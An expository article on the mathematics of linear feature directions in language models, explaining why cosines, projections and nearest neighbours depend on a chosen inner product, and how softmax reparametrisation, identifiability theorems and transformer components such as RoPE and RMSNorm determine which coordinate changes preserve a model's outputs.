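# Inner products and bases in the definition of linear feature directions

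## Directions, probes and inner products in a language model

A feature direction is a direction in a neural network's internal vector space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement. Researchers look for these directions in language models, compare them by the angle between them, add them to a model's internal state to change what it writes, and delete them to see how the model's behavior changes. Angles and deletions both depend on an inner product, a rule that defines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. A vector space admits infinitely many inner products, and the definition of the space doesn't specify which to use. Two researchers studying the same model can therefore disagree about whether two concepts are related if they use different inner products.

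### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. Most large language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a series of additions. The model starts with one vector for each token of the text. Each vector is a list of d numbers, where d can range from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer in turn (GPT-3 has 96) computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The residual stream at each position is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. An activation is the vector a network holds at a given layer while it processes an input, and most work on feature directions uses activations from the residual stream.

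After the last layer the model has a final vector for the text so far. This is the context embedding, λ(x) for a text x. The model also holds an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, again a list of d numbers. To score a token it takes the dot product of the two: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, so that

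P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the right-hand side equals 2, "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "king". This ratio depends on the context embedding and the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors.

The dot product in the softmax always pairs a context embedding with an unembedding vector, and these belong to separate spaces. It gives a score for a word in a context, but does not define an angle between two contexts or between two words.

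### Three senses of "linear representation"

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's vector spaces. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. People use the phrase in different senses. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three, each of which can be illustrated with the words "king" and "queen".

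**A shared difference between word pairs.** The vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", and the common direction represents the concept male/female. The idea goes back to *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013). They worked with a much smaller kind of network and found that king − man + woman lands very close to queen. They also wrote 8,000 grammatical analogy questions of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?" With their best vectors, the program answered 39.6 per cent correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of one per cent. To answer a question, the program first finds a target point using only vector addition and subtraction. No word sits exactly there, so it uses angles to choose an answer, picking the word whose vector has the largest cosine with the target.

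In another sense, a concept is linear if a probe can recover its value from an activation h. A probe is a linear function w·h + b, and researchers usually fit its coefficients w to labelled examples. For "king" and "queen", the log ratio above is a linear function of the context embedding. Suppose that γ(queen) − γ(king) is a positive multiple α of a shared male-to-female direction γ̄. The log ratio is then α λ(x)·γ̄, so the direction found from word pairs also works as a probe on contexts. Park and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. A French-to-Spanish direction computed from word pairs separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, and the male-to-female direction did not, as expected. A probe fitted to data can differ from this ideal one. If the French texts were mostly about men, the fitted probe could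 pick up that correlation and mix the two concepts.

**An effective intervention.** In the third sense, a concept is linear if adding a fixed vector, called a displacement, to the activation changes that concept in the output without changing others. Adding the displacement is called steering. Given the text "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most probable next word was "king". As Park and colleagues added more of a male-to-female displacement, "queen" rose to first place and "king" dropped out of the top five. They built that displacement from word pairs using a particular inner product, the causal inner product.

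On their face, the three senses have nothing to do with each other, as the speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* points out. The softmax formula links them at the final layer, but earlier layers have no such formula. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest probes and the strongest steering effects in the middle of the network, as Lee and colleagues note. Not every concept has a direction. Of the 27 concepts Park and colleagues tested, one (the relation of a thing to its part) showed no common difference, and other researchers have found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The hypothesis is therefore best assessed separately for each concept, model and layer.

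### Lengths, angles and projections

A basis is a set of d vectors such that every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates. The d numbers a computer stores for an activation are its coordinates in one basis, with one axis for each position in the list.

An inner product, or metric, takes two vectors u and v and returns the number uᵀMv. M is a symmetric d × d matrix, and it must be positive definite, which means that uᵀMu is greater than zero for every u except the zero vector. The other geometric notions follow from it:

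- The length of u is ‖u‖ = √(uᵀMu).
- The cosine of the angle between u and v is uᵀMv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
- Two vectors are orthogonal when uᵀMv = 0.
- The orthogonal projection of u onto v is (vᵀMu / vᵀMv) v. Subtracting it from u removes the direction v and leaves a remainder orthogonal to v.

When M is the identity matrix, uᵀMv is the ordinary dot product and the geometry is Euclidean. Most software computes cosines this way by default. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) warn against using cosine similarity blindly and attribute its popularity to the belief that a learned vector's direction matters more than its length. Even if that belief is right, it doesn't determine which M should define the angle.

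The vectors u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) are orthogonal under the identity, since uᵀv = 1 − 1 = 0. Under the inner product defined by the diagonal matrix M = diag(1, 4), uᵀMv = 1 − 4 = −3, and both vectors have squared length 1 + 4 = 5. The cosine between them is then −3/5 = −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. If u and v stood for two concepts, an analyst would call them unrelated under the identity but substantially opposed under M.

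Using the new metric is equivalent to changing the units on the second axis so that its coordinates double, which turns the vectors into (1, 2) and (1, −2), and then taking the ordinary dot product. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the general rule that applying an invertible matrix D to every vector and then using the ordinary dot product gives the same result as keeping the original vectors and using the metric M = DᵀD. Here D = diag(1, 2).

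The choice of inner product affects the result of deleting a direction as well as the angle between directions. Under the identity, u and v are orthogonal, so removing v from u leaves u unchanged. Under diag(1, 4), the projection of u onto v is −0.6 v, or (−0.6, 0.6), and subtracting it from u leaves (1.6, 0.4). Both analysts would report that they had projected out v, but they would pass different vectors to the next layer.

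The example generalizes. For any two vectors that are not multiples of each other, a suitable M can make their cosine any number strictly between −1 and 1. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that methods based on linear representations often assume a flat or Euclidean geometry without saying so, and they see little reason to expect the assumption to hold.

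### Which operations need an inner product

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a constant difference, a linear readout and a sum of feature vectors all make sense in a space with no inner product. The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* therefore overstates the case in saying that everything researchers care about in linear representations requires one. Researchers usually introduce the metric M when they report cosines or lengths as evidence for a linear representation. Yao, Li and Liu also separate common quantities that depend on M only up to an overall factor from those that depend on the factor too. For example, doubling M leaves every cosine unchanged but multiplies every length by √2. The table below follows their division and adds a few everyday operations.

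| Operation | Does it need an inner product? |
|---|---|
| Adding, subtracting or averaging vectors | No |
| Difference between two mean activations | No |
| Span of a set of vectors, and its dimension | No |
| A probe's reading on an activation | No |
| Cosine, angle, orthogonality | Yes, up to an overall factor |
| Orthogonal projection, removal of a direction | Yes, up to an overall factor |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes, up to an overall factor |
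| Principal components | Yes, up to an overall factor |
| Length of a vector, distance between two vectors | Yes, including the overall factor |

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, so defining it requires only addition and scaling. The same is true of a difference of means, a common way to find a displacement, such as the difference between the average activations on honest and dishonest answers. Stretching an axis stretches this difference exactly as it stretches every activation, so the result is still the difference between the two means.

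Reading a probe doesn't require an inner product between activations, although the formula w·h resembles one, because w is a list of coefficients. If an activation is (1, 1) and the probe is (3, 1), the reading is 4. If we stretch the second axis by two and halve the second coefficient to match, the activation becomes (1, 2), the probe becomes (3, 1/2), and the reading is still 3 + 1 = 4. Because its coefficients shrink where activations stretch, a probe is a different kind of object from a displacement, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. When fitting a probe, however, practitioners often add a penalty on the squared length of w to keep the coefficients small, and Yao and colleagues note that this penalty introduces a metric.

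Nearest neighbours depend on the metric. Under the identity, the point (0, 1) is closer to the origin than (1.5, 0) is. Under diag(1, 4), its distance from the origin becomes 2, and the order reverses. The order of principal components, the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, can also change. Suppose the points have variance 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The first axis is then the leading component under the identity. Using diag(1, 4) amounts to stretching the second axis by two, which raises its variance to 4 and makes it the leading component. Finding a concept's direction by principal components therefore uses an inner product even before the direction is compared with anything, whereas finding it by subtracting two means does not.

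Claims about what a model values often rest on the lower half of this table. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 20 human values and compared the cosines between them with a psychological theory that arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The best method reached a rank correlation of 0.51, and they conclude that such methods recover the structure of human values. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 between probes that detect a value and the directions that steer towards it, and infers that detection and control occupy different subspaces. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a model's estimate of whether its current attempt will succeed. They found a direction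 by subtracting means, which needs no metric, and then measured new text by its cosine with that direction, which depends on the metric. All these figures use the default metric, and another would change them. Twenty vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are normally linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). If so, one choice of M would bring their cosines arbitrarily close to the theory's circle, and another would make all twenty orthogonal. Abootorabi and colleagues did not tune M to fit the theory, so their correlation still needs explaining, but it depends on the inner product as well as the model. Adding a particular vector to the activations, by contrast, has the same effect whatever the metric. For example, when Jiang and colleagues pushed activations towards the low end of their axis, the model abandoned its approach to mathematics problems more often.

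## Why matching outputs do not determine an inner product

A language model's training loss does not determine the right inner product, because it depends on the model's vectors only through the softmax probabilities. Park and colleagues show that these probabilities do not fix the angles between concepts, so they give researchers no reason to prefer one matrix M over another. For any M, there is a second model with exactly the same probabilities whose ordinary dot products between concept directions equal the first model's inner products under M.

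### A change that the softmax cancels

Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and every context embedding λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. The score of a token in a context becomes

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ + β) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ + λᵀA⁻¹β = λ·γ + λᵀA⁻¹β.

A⁻¹ and A cancel in the first term, which leaves the old score. The second term depends on the context but not on the token, so it adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax divides it out, leaving every probability unchanged. A change of internal coordinates like this one, with a compensating change elsewhere that keeps the outputs the same, is called a reparametrisation or, to use a term from physics, a gauge transformation.

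The concept directions do change. The constant β cancels in a difference such as γ(queen) − γ(king), so the new difference is A times the old one. If u and v are two such differences, their new dot product is (Au)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀAᵀAv, which is their old inner product under M = AᵀA, as with the stretched axis earlier. Every positive definite matrix has the form AᵀA for some invertible A, so any inner product can be obtained this way.

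Let A = diag(1, 2), so that AᵀA = diag(1, 4), the matrix from the earlier numerical example. Let u = (1, 1) be the difference between "queen" and "king", v = (1, −1) the difference between the French "roi" and "king", and (3, 1) the context embedding. The score gaps are 3 + 1 = 4 for u and 3 − 1 = 2 for v. Multiplying the differences by A and the context by A⁻ᵀ changes u to (1, 2), v to (1, −2) and the context to (3, 0.5). The gaps are still 4 and 2, so "queen" is still e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "king", but the cosine between the two concepts changes from 0 to −0.6.

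Angles between contexts change in the opposite direction. The reparametrisation multiplies unembedding vectors by A and context embeddings by A⁻ᵀ, so the new dot product between context embeddings corresponds to the matrix M⁻¹, here diag(1, 1/4). The context embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6. Unembedding vectors with the same original coordinates also start at right angles, but the reparametrisation widens the angle between them.

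Two models that use different coordinates but assign the same probabilities can produce different outputs after an analyst deletes the same direction from both. Suppose the analyst wants to remove the displacement (1, 1) from the context embedding (3, 1). In the original model, projecting it out with the ordinary dot product leaves (1, −1), and the logit gap between "queen" and "king" falls from 4 to 0, making the two words equally probable. In the second model, the same displacement is (1, 0.5) and the same context is (3, 0.5). Projection leaves (0.4, −0.8), so the gap is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, and "king" is now about 3.3 times as probable as "queen".

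An inner product can avoid this problem if its matrix changes along with the coordinates. When each vector u becomes Au, replacing M by A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹ keeps every value uᵀMv the same. An analyst who used the identity in the first model would need diag(1, 1/4) in the second, which makes (1, 2) and (1, −2) orthogonal, since 1 − 4/4 = 0. The default dot product uses the identity in both models, which is why its value changes.

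### Which models share the same outputs

Other changes might also leave the outputs unchanged. If some of them were nonlinear, a straight line in one model could be a curve in another, and whether a feature is a direction would depend on the coordinates. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) rules out such changes for the context embeddings, under a condition on the vocabulary.

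Their proof is short. Suppose two models with d-dimensional vectors assign the same probabilities to every token in every context. Then they also agree on every log ratio between two tokens, and each log ratio is the dot product of the context embedding with a difference of unembedding vectors. Pick d pairs of tokens and put their differences side by side as the columns of a d × d matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. For every context x,

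Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x),

because both sides list the same d log ratios. If L′ is invertible, λ′(x) equals (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ times λ(x). That matrix contains no x, so a single linear map carries every context embedding of the first model to its counterpart in the second. The map is invertible if L is.

The diversity condition requires that there be d pairs for which both matrices are invertible. For a fixed vocabulary, this takes at least d + 1 tokens, since d + 1 points give at most d independent differences. Language models usually have more than enough tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000, and its vectors have at most a couple of thousand dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and more than nine dimensions fails the condition. When there are enough tokens, Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, because vectors that start from random values almost never have exactly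 dependent differences.

A similar argument with contexts and tokens exchanged gives a linear map between the unembedding vectors. If the context embeddings also span the space, the two maps must be A⁻ᵀ and A for the same A, up to the constant β. The family of models that Park and colleagues construct then contains exactly the models of the same dimension that have the same outputs.

Roeder and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come to this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear maps that maximize the correlation between two sets of vectors; an average correlation of 1 means that one set is a linear transformation of the other. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional vectors, two networks with different random starts approached a linear match after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained to match patches of photographs,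 the correlation rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Roeder and colleagues then ran about 2,000 sentences through four published sizes of GPT-2 and found much higher correlations at the last layer than at three earlier ones. This agrees with the theorem, which covers only the vectors that enter the softmax. The support is loose, though, because the four models have different widths and the theorem requires equal ones.

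### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its result covers models of different widths and models that fail the diversity condition, and describes exactly what such models must have in common.

Consider a model with three-dimensional vectors in which every difference between unembedding vectors has 0 as its third coordinate. The third coordinate of a context embedding is then multiplied by zero whenever two tokens are compared, so it has no effect on any probability. A second model could store anything in that coordinate, including a nonlinear function of the text, and a third could drop it and work in two dimensions. All three would produce the same outputs, but the full context embeddings of the first two may not be related by any linear map. Marconato and colleagues therefore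 project both the embeddings and the unembeddings onto the subspaces that contribute to the scores. They prove that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if these projected parts are related by invertible linear maps that preserve the dot products between them. The dimension of the contributing part, which they call the effective complexity, is always the same for models with the same outputs, and it is 2 for all three models in the example.

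From this they work out which linear properties such models share. Their central case is a question appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if its embedding of the text plus the question equals a fixed matrix times its embedding of the text alone, plus a fixed vector, at least in the directions that matter for the possible answers. Then a linear probe on the embedding of the text alone recovers the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if asked.

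Under two conditions, this property holds in either all models with a given next-token distribution or none of them. The subspace of answer tokens being studied must lie within the part of the unembedding space that contributes to the scores, and the directions that the matrix reads from the text must lie within the contributing part of the context space. Without the second condition, the relevant information could lie in coordinates that vary arbitrarily among models with the same next-token distribution. Models that satisfy the diversity condition meet both requirements because the contributing part of each space is then the whole space.

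Marconato and colleagues show that, within the contributing part, the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man" exactly when the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a constant multiple of the second pair's in every context. The parallel arrows of the word-pair experiments therefore correspond to a regularity in the model's predictions, which anyone could in principle check from the probabilities alone. Orthogonality cannot be checked this way, because for two concept directions that are not parallel, some models with the same outputs have them at right angles under the default dot product and others do not.

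The theory doesn't explain everything researchers see. Plots of leading principal components often show neatly parallel word pairs, but a model that fails the diversity condition could have distortions outside the contributing part large enough to hide this pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions must be small in models that show the pattern. Either the diversity condition happens to hold, or something about the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others.

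Two trained models also seem unlikely ever to have exactly the same distribution. Both would need enough capacity to reproduce the distribution of the training text, and even then they could not match it exactly, because some sequences never occur in real text and the softmax cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero. The theorem also assumes a shared vocabulary, which models from different companies rarely have.

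### Models whose outputs nearly match

When two models' output distributions are close but not exactly equal, their context embeddings can be far from any linear match. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this can happen even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, is arbitrarily small.

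The construction starts with a classifier whose classes are arranged around a circle, each with its own cluster of inputs. A second classifier has the same clusters in a shuffled order. Both give every input the same most probable class, but they rank the other classes differently because each class has different neighbours. Lengthening all the unembedding vectors pushes the top class's probability towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the two output distributions become nearly identical while the context embeddings stay the same. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings never exceeded 0.001.

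Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, larger than the starting value in the simulation. The example therefore shows that equally good models can differ internally, but not how often models with nearly identical outputs do.

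Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions, which compares log probabilities across the labels, including very improbable ones. If two models are close by this measure, their embeddings are guaranteed to be similar. In small synthetic tasks, networks with 256 units per layer were closer to each other by this measure, and had more similar embeddings, than networks with 16. The guarantee was too weak to be informative for the CIFAR-10 models.

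In practice, the inner product may therefore be even less determined than the freedom to choose the matrix A implies. Two language models can give nearly the same probabilities to the same few plausible next words and differ mainly on words that neither would ever produce. The proof by log ratios relies on those words as much as on the others. However, trained models may resemble each other more than their outputs require. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved steering directions between language models of different families and found that a rotation, which preserves angles, worked 92 per cent as well as the best linear map.

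### Hidden layers and recommender systems

The results so far concern the model's last step, whereas most feature directions come from earlier layers. The algebra is the same wherever a linear layer is applied to an activation. If the next layer computes Wh from the activation h, then for any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

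Cain applied such changes to two trained networks and measured the effect on the usual similarity statistics. The networks were a two-layer classifier of handwritten digits and a small convolutional network that reached 68 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after five passes through the data. Both networks' predictions stayed the same, and their raw scores changed by only about 0.00001, which is rounding error. But the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.133 on average in the digits network and by 0.050 in the CIFAR-10 network.

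He also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The overlap between the two lists, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either list, was about 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share between eight and nine members, so the change replaced about 1.6 neighbours in ten. Cain reads the overlap as 28 per cent of neighbours changing, which overstates the change.

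These figures reflect Cain's choice of D as much as the networks. To separate the two, he varied the condition number of D (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest) on the CIFAR-10 network. At a condition number of 1, D is a rotation up to scale, so the cosines don't change. At 20, the average change in cosine was about 0.08, the overlap fell to about 0.63, and 37 per cent of activations had a different nearest neighbour. A more extreme D would have changed these measures more without changing the predictions.

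Both are small networks with a linear readout directly after the layer, so the readout can compensate exactly for any D. Cain notes that the normalisation layers and residual pathways of a large transformer may narrow the choice. His experiments confirm the algebra and give a sense of scale, but they don't establish how much freedom a language model has in its middle layers. Identifiability theory doesn't help much there either, since Nielsen and colleagues describe results for intermediate layers as an open problem.

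Steck and colleagues at Netflix had earlier found the same problem in recommender systems. They studied matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Under one common training objective, stretching an axis for users and shrinking it by the same factor for items leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling makes all the item vectors orthogonal, so no two different items count as similar.

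A second common objective removes the problem, at least formally, by penalizing the sizes of the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Its solution is unique up to a rotation, which does not change cosines. The two objectives differ only in what they penalize, so a choice people make to improve accuracy also determines which items count as similar. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are good measures of similarity in meaning.

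Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching an axis violates that constraint, provided the items point in enough different directions. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. Bouhsine is right about models trained with this constraint, but the softmax formula for language models doesn't impose it on unembedding vectors.

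### An audit of common quantities

Beyond asking which quantities need an inner product, Yao and colleagues record the largest group of transformations that preserves each one. A group here is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. They use three main ones, each contained in the one before:

- **Affine transformations** apply any invertible matrix and then any shift, so they can stretch some axes more than others.
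- **Similarities** allow only rotations, reflections, shifts and a uniform change of scale.
- **Isometries** are similarities that keep the scale fixed.

The table gives a shortened version of their audit.

| Quantity | Largest group that preserves it | What the quantity relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension and span of a set of centred activations | Affine | Linear dependence |
| Dimension of the overlap between two subspaces | Affine | Linear dependence |
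| Canonical correlations between two models | Affine | Linear relations after centring |
| Cosine, angle, orthogonality | Similarity | Inner product up to a factor |
| Leading principal subspace | Similarity | Order of the variances |
| Agreement between lists of nearest neighbours | Similarity | Order of the distances |
| Linear CKA, which compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs | Similarity | Dot products up to a factor |
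| Length of a vector, size of a steering displacement | Isometry | Inner product including the factor |
| Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation | Isometry | Inner product including the factor |

Quantities higher in the table support stronger claims. If two subspaces overlap in three dimensions, they overlap in three dimensions in every linear redescription of the model, whereas a cosine of 0.3 is guaranteed only in one redescription and its rotated or rescaled copies. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group of transformations under which it remains true. They don't object to cosines or lengths, but they want researchers to state the narrower claims those quantities support.

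An analysis with several steps is usually only as general as its most restrictive step. A researcher might find a direction by subtracting two means, which is compatible with any affine transformation, then compare it with another direction by cosine and use its length to set the strength of an intervention. The result is guaranteed to hold only under isometries. Yao and colleagues find a similar change in requirements between steps in Arditi and colleagues' study of how models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues added a difference of means to the activations in one experiment and projected out its direction in another. Both interventions worked, but only the second needs an inner product, so together they don't straightforwardly support one claim about one object.

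The same problem affects some of the evidence for linear identifiability. CCA alone gives the same result after any invertible linear change. But for GPT-2, Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA, a variant that first discards all but the leading principal components, and which components lead depends on the inner product. Their finding that the last layers match best up to a linear map therefore depends partly on the default dot product.

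If we use only quantities from the top of the table, we may be unable to distinguish models when the sample is small. When a layer has at least as many dimensions as the sample has inputs, an invertible linear map can generally transform any set of activations exactly into any other. A measure that is unchanged by all such maps therefore gives every pair of models a perfect similarity score, as Yao and colleagues point out, citing Kornblith and colleagues. For example, with 1,000 texts and 4,000 dimensions, a perfect score would not be evidence that two models are similar.

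Yao and colleagues require the chosen group to include every transformation that the architecture allows without a change in the model's function, so a researcher cannot simply decide that only isometries count. If a statistic takes different values on two sets of weights that compute the same function, it describes the weights rather than the function. A researcher may still report it for the particular weights that a training run produced, but a more general claim needs evidence that the value is stable across training runs. The architecture allows a much wider range of these transformations for the query and key vectors inside an attention layer than for the residual stream.

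## How architecture, training and sparsity single out axes

Cain's small networks could absorb any invertible change of coordinates, but a transformer cannot do so everywhere. Which changes it can absorb depends on the operation applied to the activation next. Attention heads allow almost any invertible change to their internal coordinates, feedforward layers tie their neurons to particular axes, and normalisation limits changes in the residual stream to little more than rotations. Training can also favour some axes where the architecture treats them all alike.

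### Inside an attention head

An attention head multiplies the activation at one position in the text by a matrix W_Q to produce a query q. It multiplies the activations at that position and earlier ones by a matrix W_K to produce keys k. The dot product q·k sets how strongly the key's position influences the query's. As with the softmax, replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K leaves every dot product unchanged for any invertible matrix Λ.

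Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product on the keys is preserved under every allowed change. Suppose b were preserved. Multiplying all keys by any positive constant c is an allowed change, so b(v, w) = b(cv, cw) = c²b(v, w), and b must be zero. Cosines are not preserved either, because Λ can stretch one axis more than another.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current models use, removes most of this freedom to change coordinates. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair, so scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. To preserve the scores, a change of coordinates must now commute with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues derive that, when the speeds all differ, the only allowed changes rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head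 with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

Rescaling a pair of coordinates can still change angles. The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles. Doubling the first pair of coordinates in every key turns them into (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6. Halving the first pair in every query keeps the attention scores the same.

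This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using cosines between stored keys to choose which ones to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different keys. They propose a distance that avoids the problem:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur.

This is the average squared change in the score when k₂ replaces k₁. If Λ stretches the queries, Ω stretches with them and the keys shrink to match, so the distance stays the same. The rest of the computation thus supplies a metric that the key space lacks by itself, but this metric depends on which texts produced the queries.

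A head also computes value vectors, averages them using weights derived from the scores, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The averaging and the multiplication are both linear, so applying the inverse change to the output matrix cancels any invertible linear change to the values.

### Neurons in the feedforward layers

A feedforward layer multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other axes.

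ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation has changed the result, and no later linear layer can correct this for every input.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering the neurons doesn't change a network's output, and that with ReLU, neither does multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number. Smoother functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, lack this scaling symmetry. Gated layers have it because each neuron's value is the product of a nonlinear term and a linear one, so scaling down the next matrix can exactly cancel scaling up the linear term.

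A privileged basis doesn't always determine an inner product. A ReLU or gated layer fixes the axes but not the scale along each one. An analyst who declares two neurons orthogonal can still choose between the identity and diag(1, 4), which give different inner products for every pair of directions that mix the two neurons.

### Normalisation and Euclidean length

Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so any invertible change would cancel there as well if there were no normalisation. But many recent models apply RMSNorm before each layer. It divides the activation by its Euclidean length, up to a constant factor that depends only on the number of dimensions.

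Consider the activations (1, 1) and (3, 1), with lengths 1.41 and 3.16. If we stretch the second axis by two, the lengths become 2.24 and 3.61. If we then normalise and undo the stretch, the first activation is 63 per cent of the size it would have had without the stretch, and the second is 88 per cent. These ratios differ between inputs, so no fixed change to the next weight matrix can compensate.

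A rotation causes no such trouble because it preserves length. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function after any orthogonal change of coordinates in its residual stream. The proof rotates the token embeddings and the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and applies the reverse rotation in every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding matrix. RMSNorm's output rotates with its input, and the sum of two rotated vectors is the rotated sum, so the rotation carries through to the unembedding matrix, which cancels it. Multiplying the whole stream by one constant also leaves the function unchanged, because RMSNorm divides the constant out.

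SliceGPT uses this freedom to shrink models by rotating the activations onto their principal components and deleting the coordinates with the least variance. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to remove up to a quarter of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on zero-shot tasks.

The learned scales in RMSNorm and the mean subtraction in LayerNorm don't single out axes, because both can be moved into neighboring weight matrices. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale after dividing by the length. *QuaRot* (2024) moves these scales into the next weight matrix before rotating a model. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this distinguishes the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into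 the preceding matrices, which converts the network to RMSNorm without changing its output.

| Component | Changes that leave the outputs the same | Do cosines keep their values? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Separate rotation and rescaling of each pair of coordinates | No |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Neurons with ReLU or gating | Reordering, rescaling of single neurons | No |
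| Neurons with GELU, no gating | Reordering | Yes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotation, reflection, one overall rescaling | Yes |

### Is the Euclidean inner product the model's own?

The architecture gives the Euclidean inner product a role in the residual stream, because RMSNorm computes √(xᵀx). Replacing this with √(xᵀMx), for a matrix M other than the identity, would generally change the model's predictions. Cosines between residual-stream vectors also pass Yao and colleagues' test, because every change in the table's last row preserves them. The length of a steering displacement passes only if it is stated relative to the typical length of an activation.

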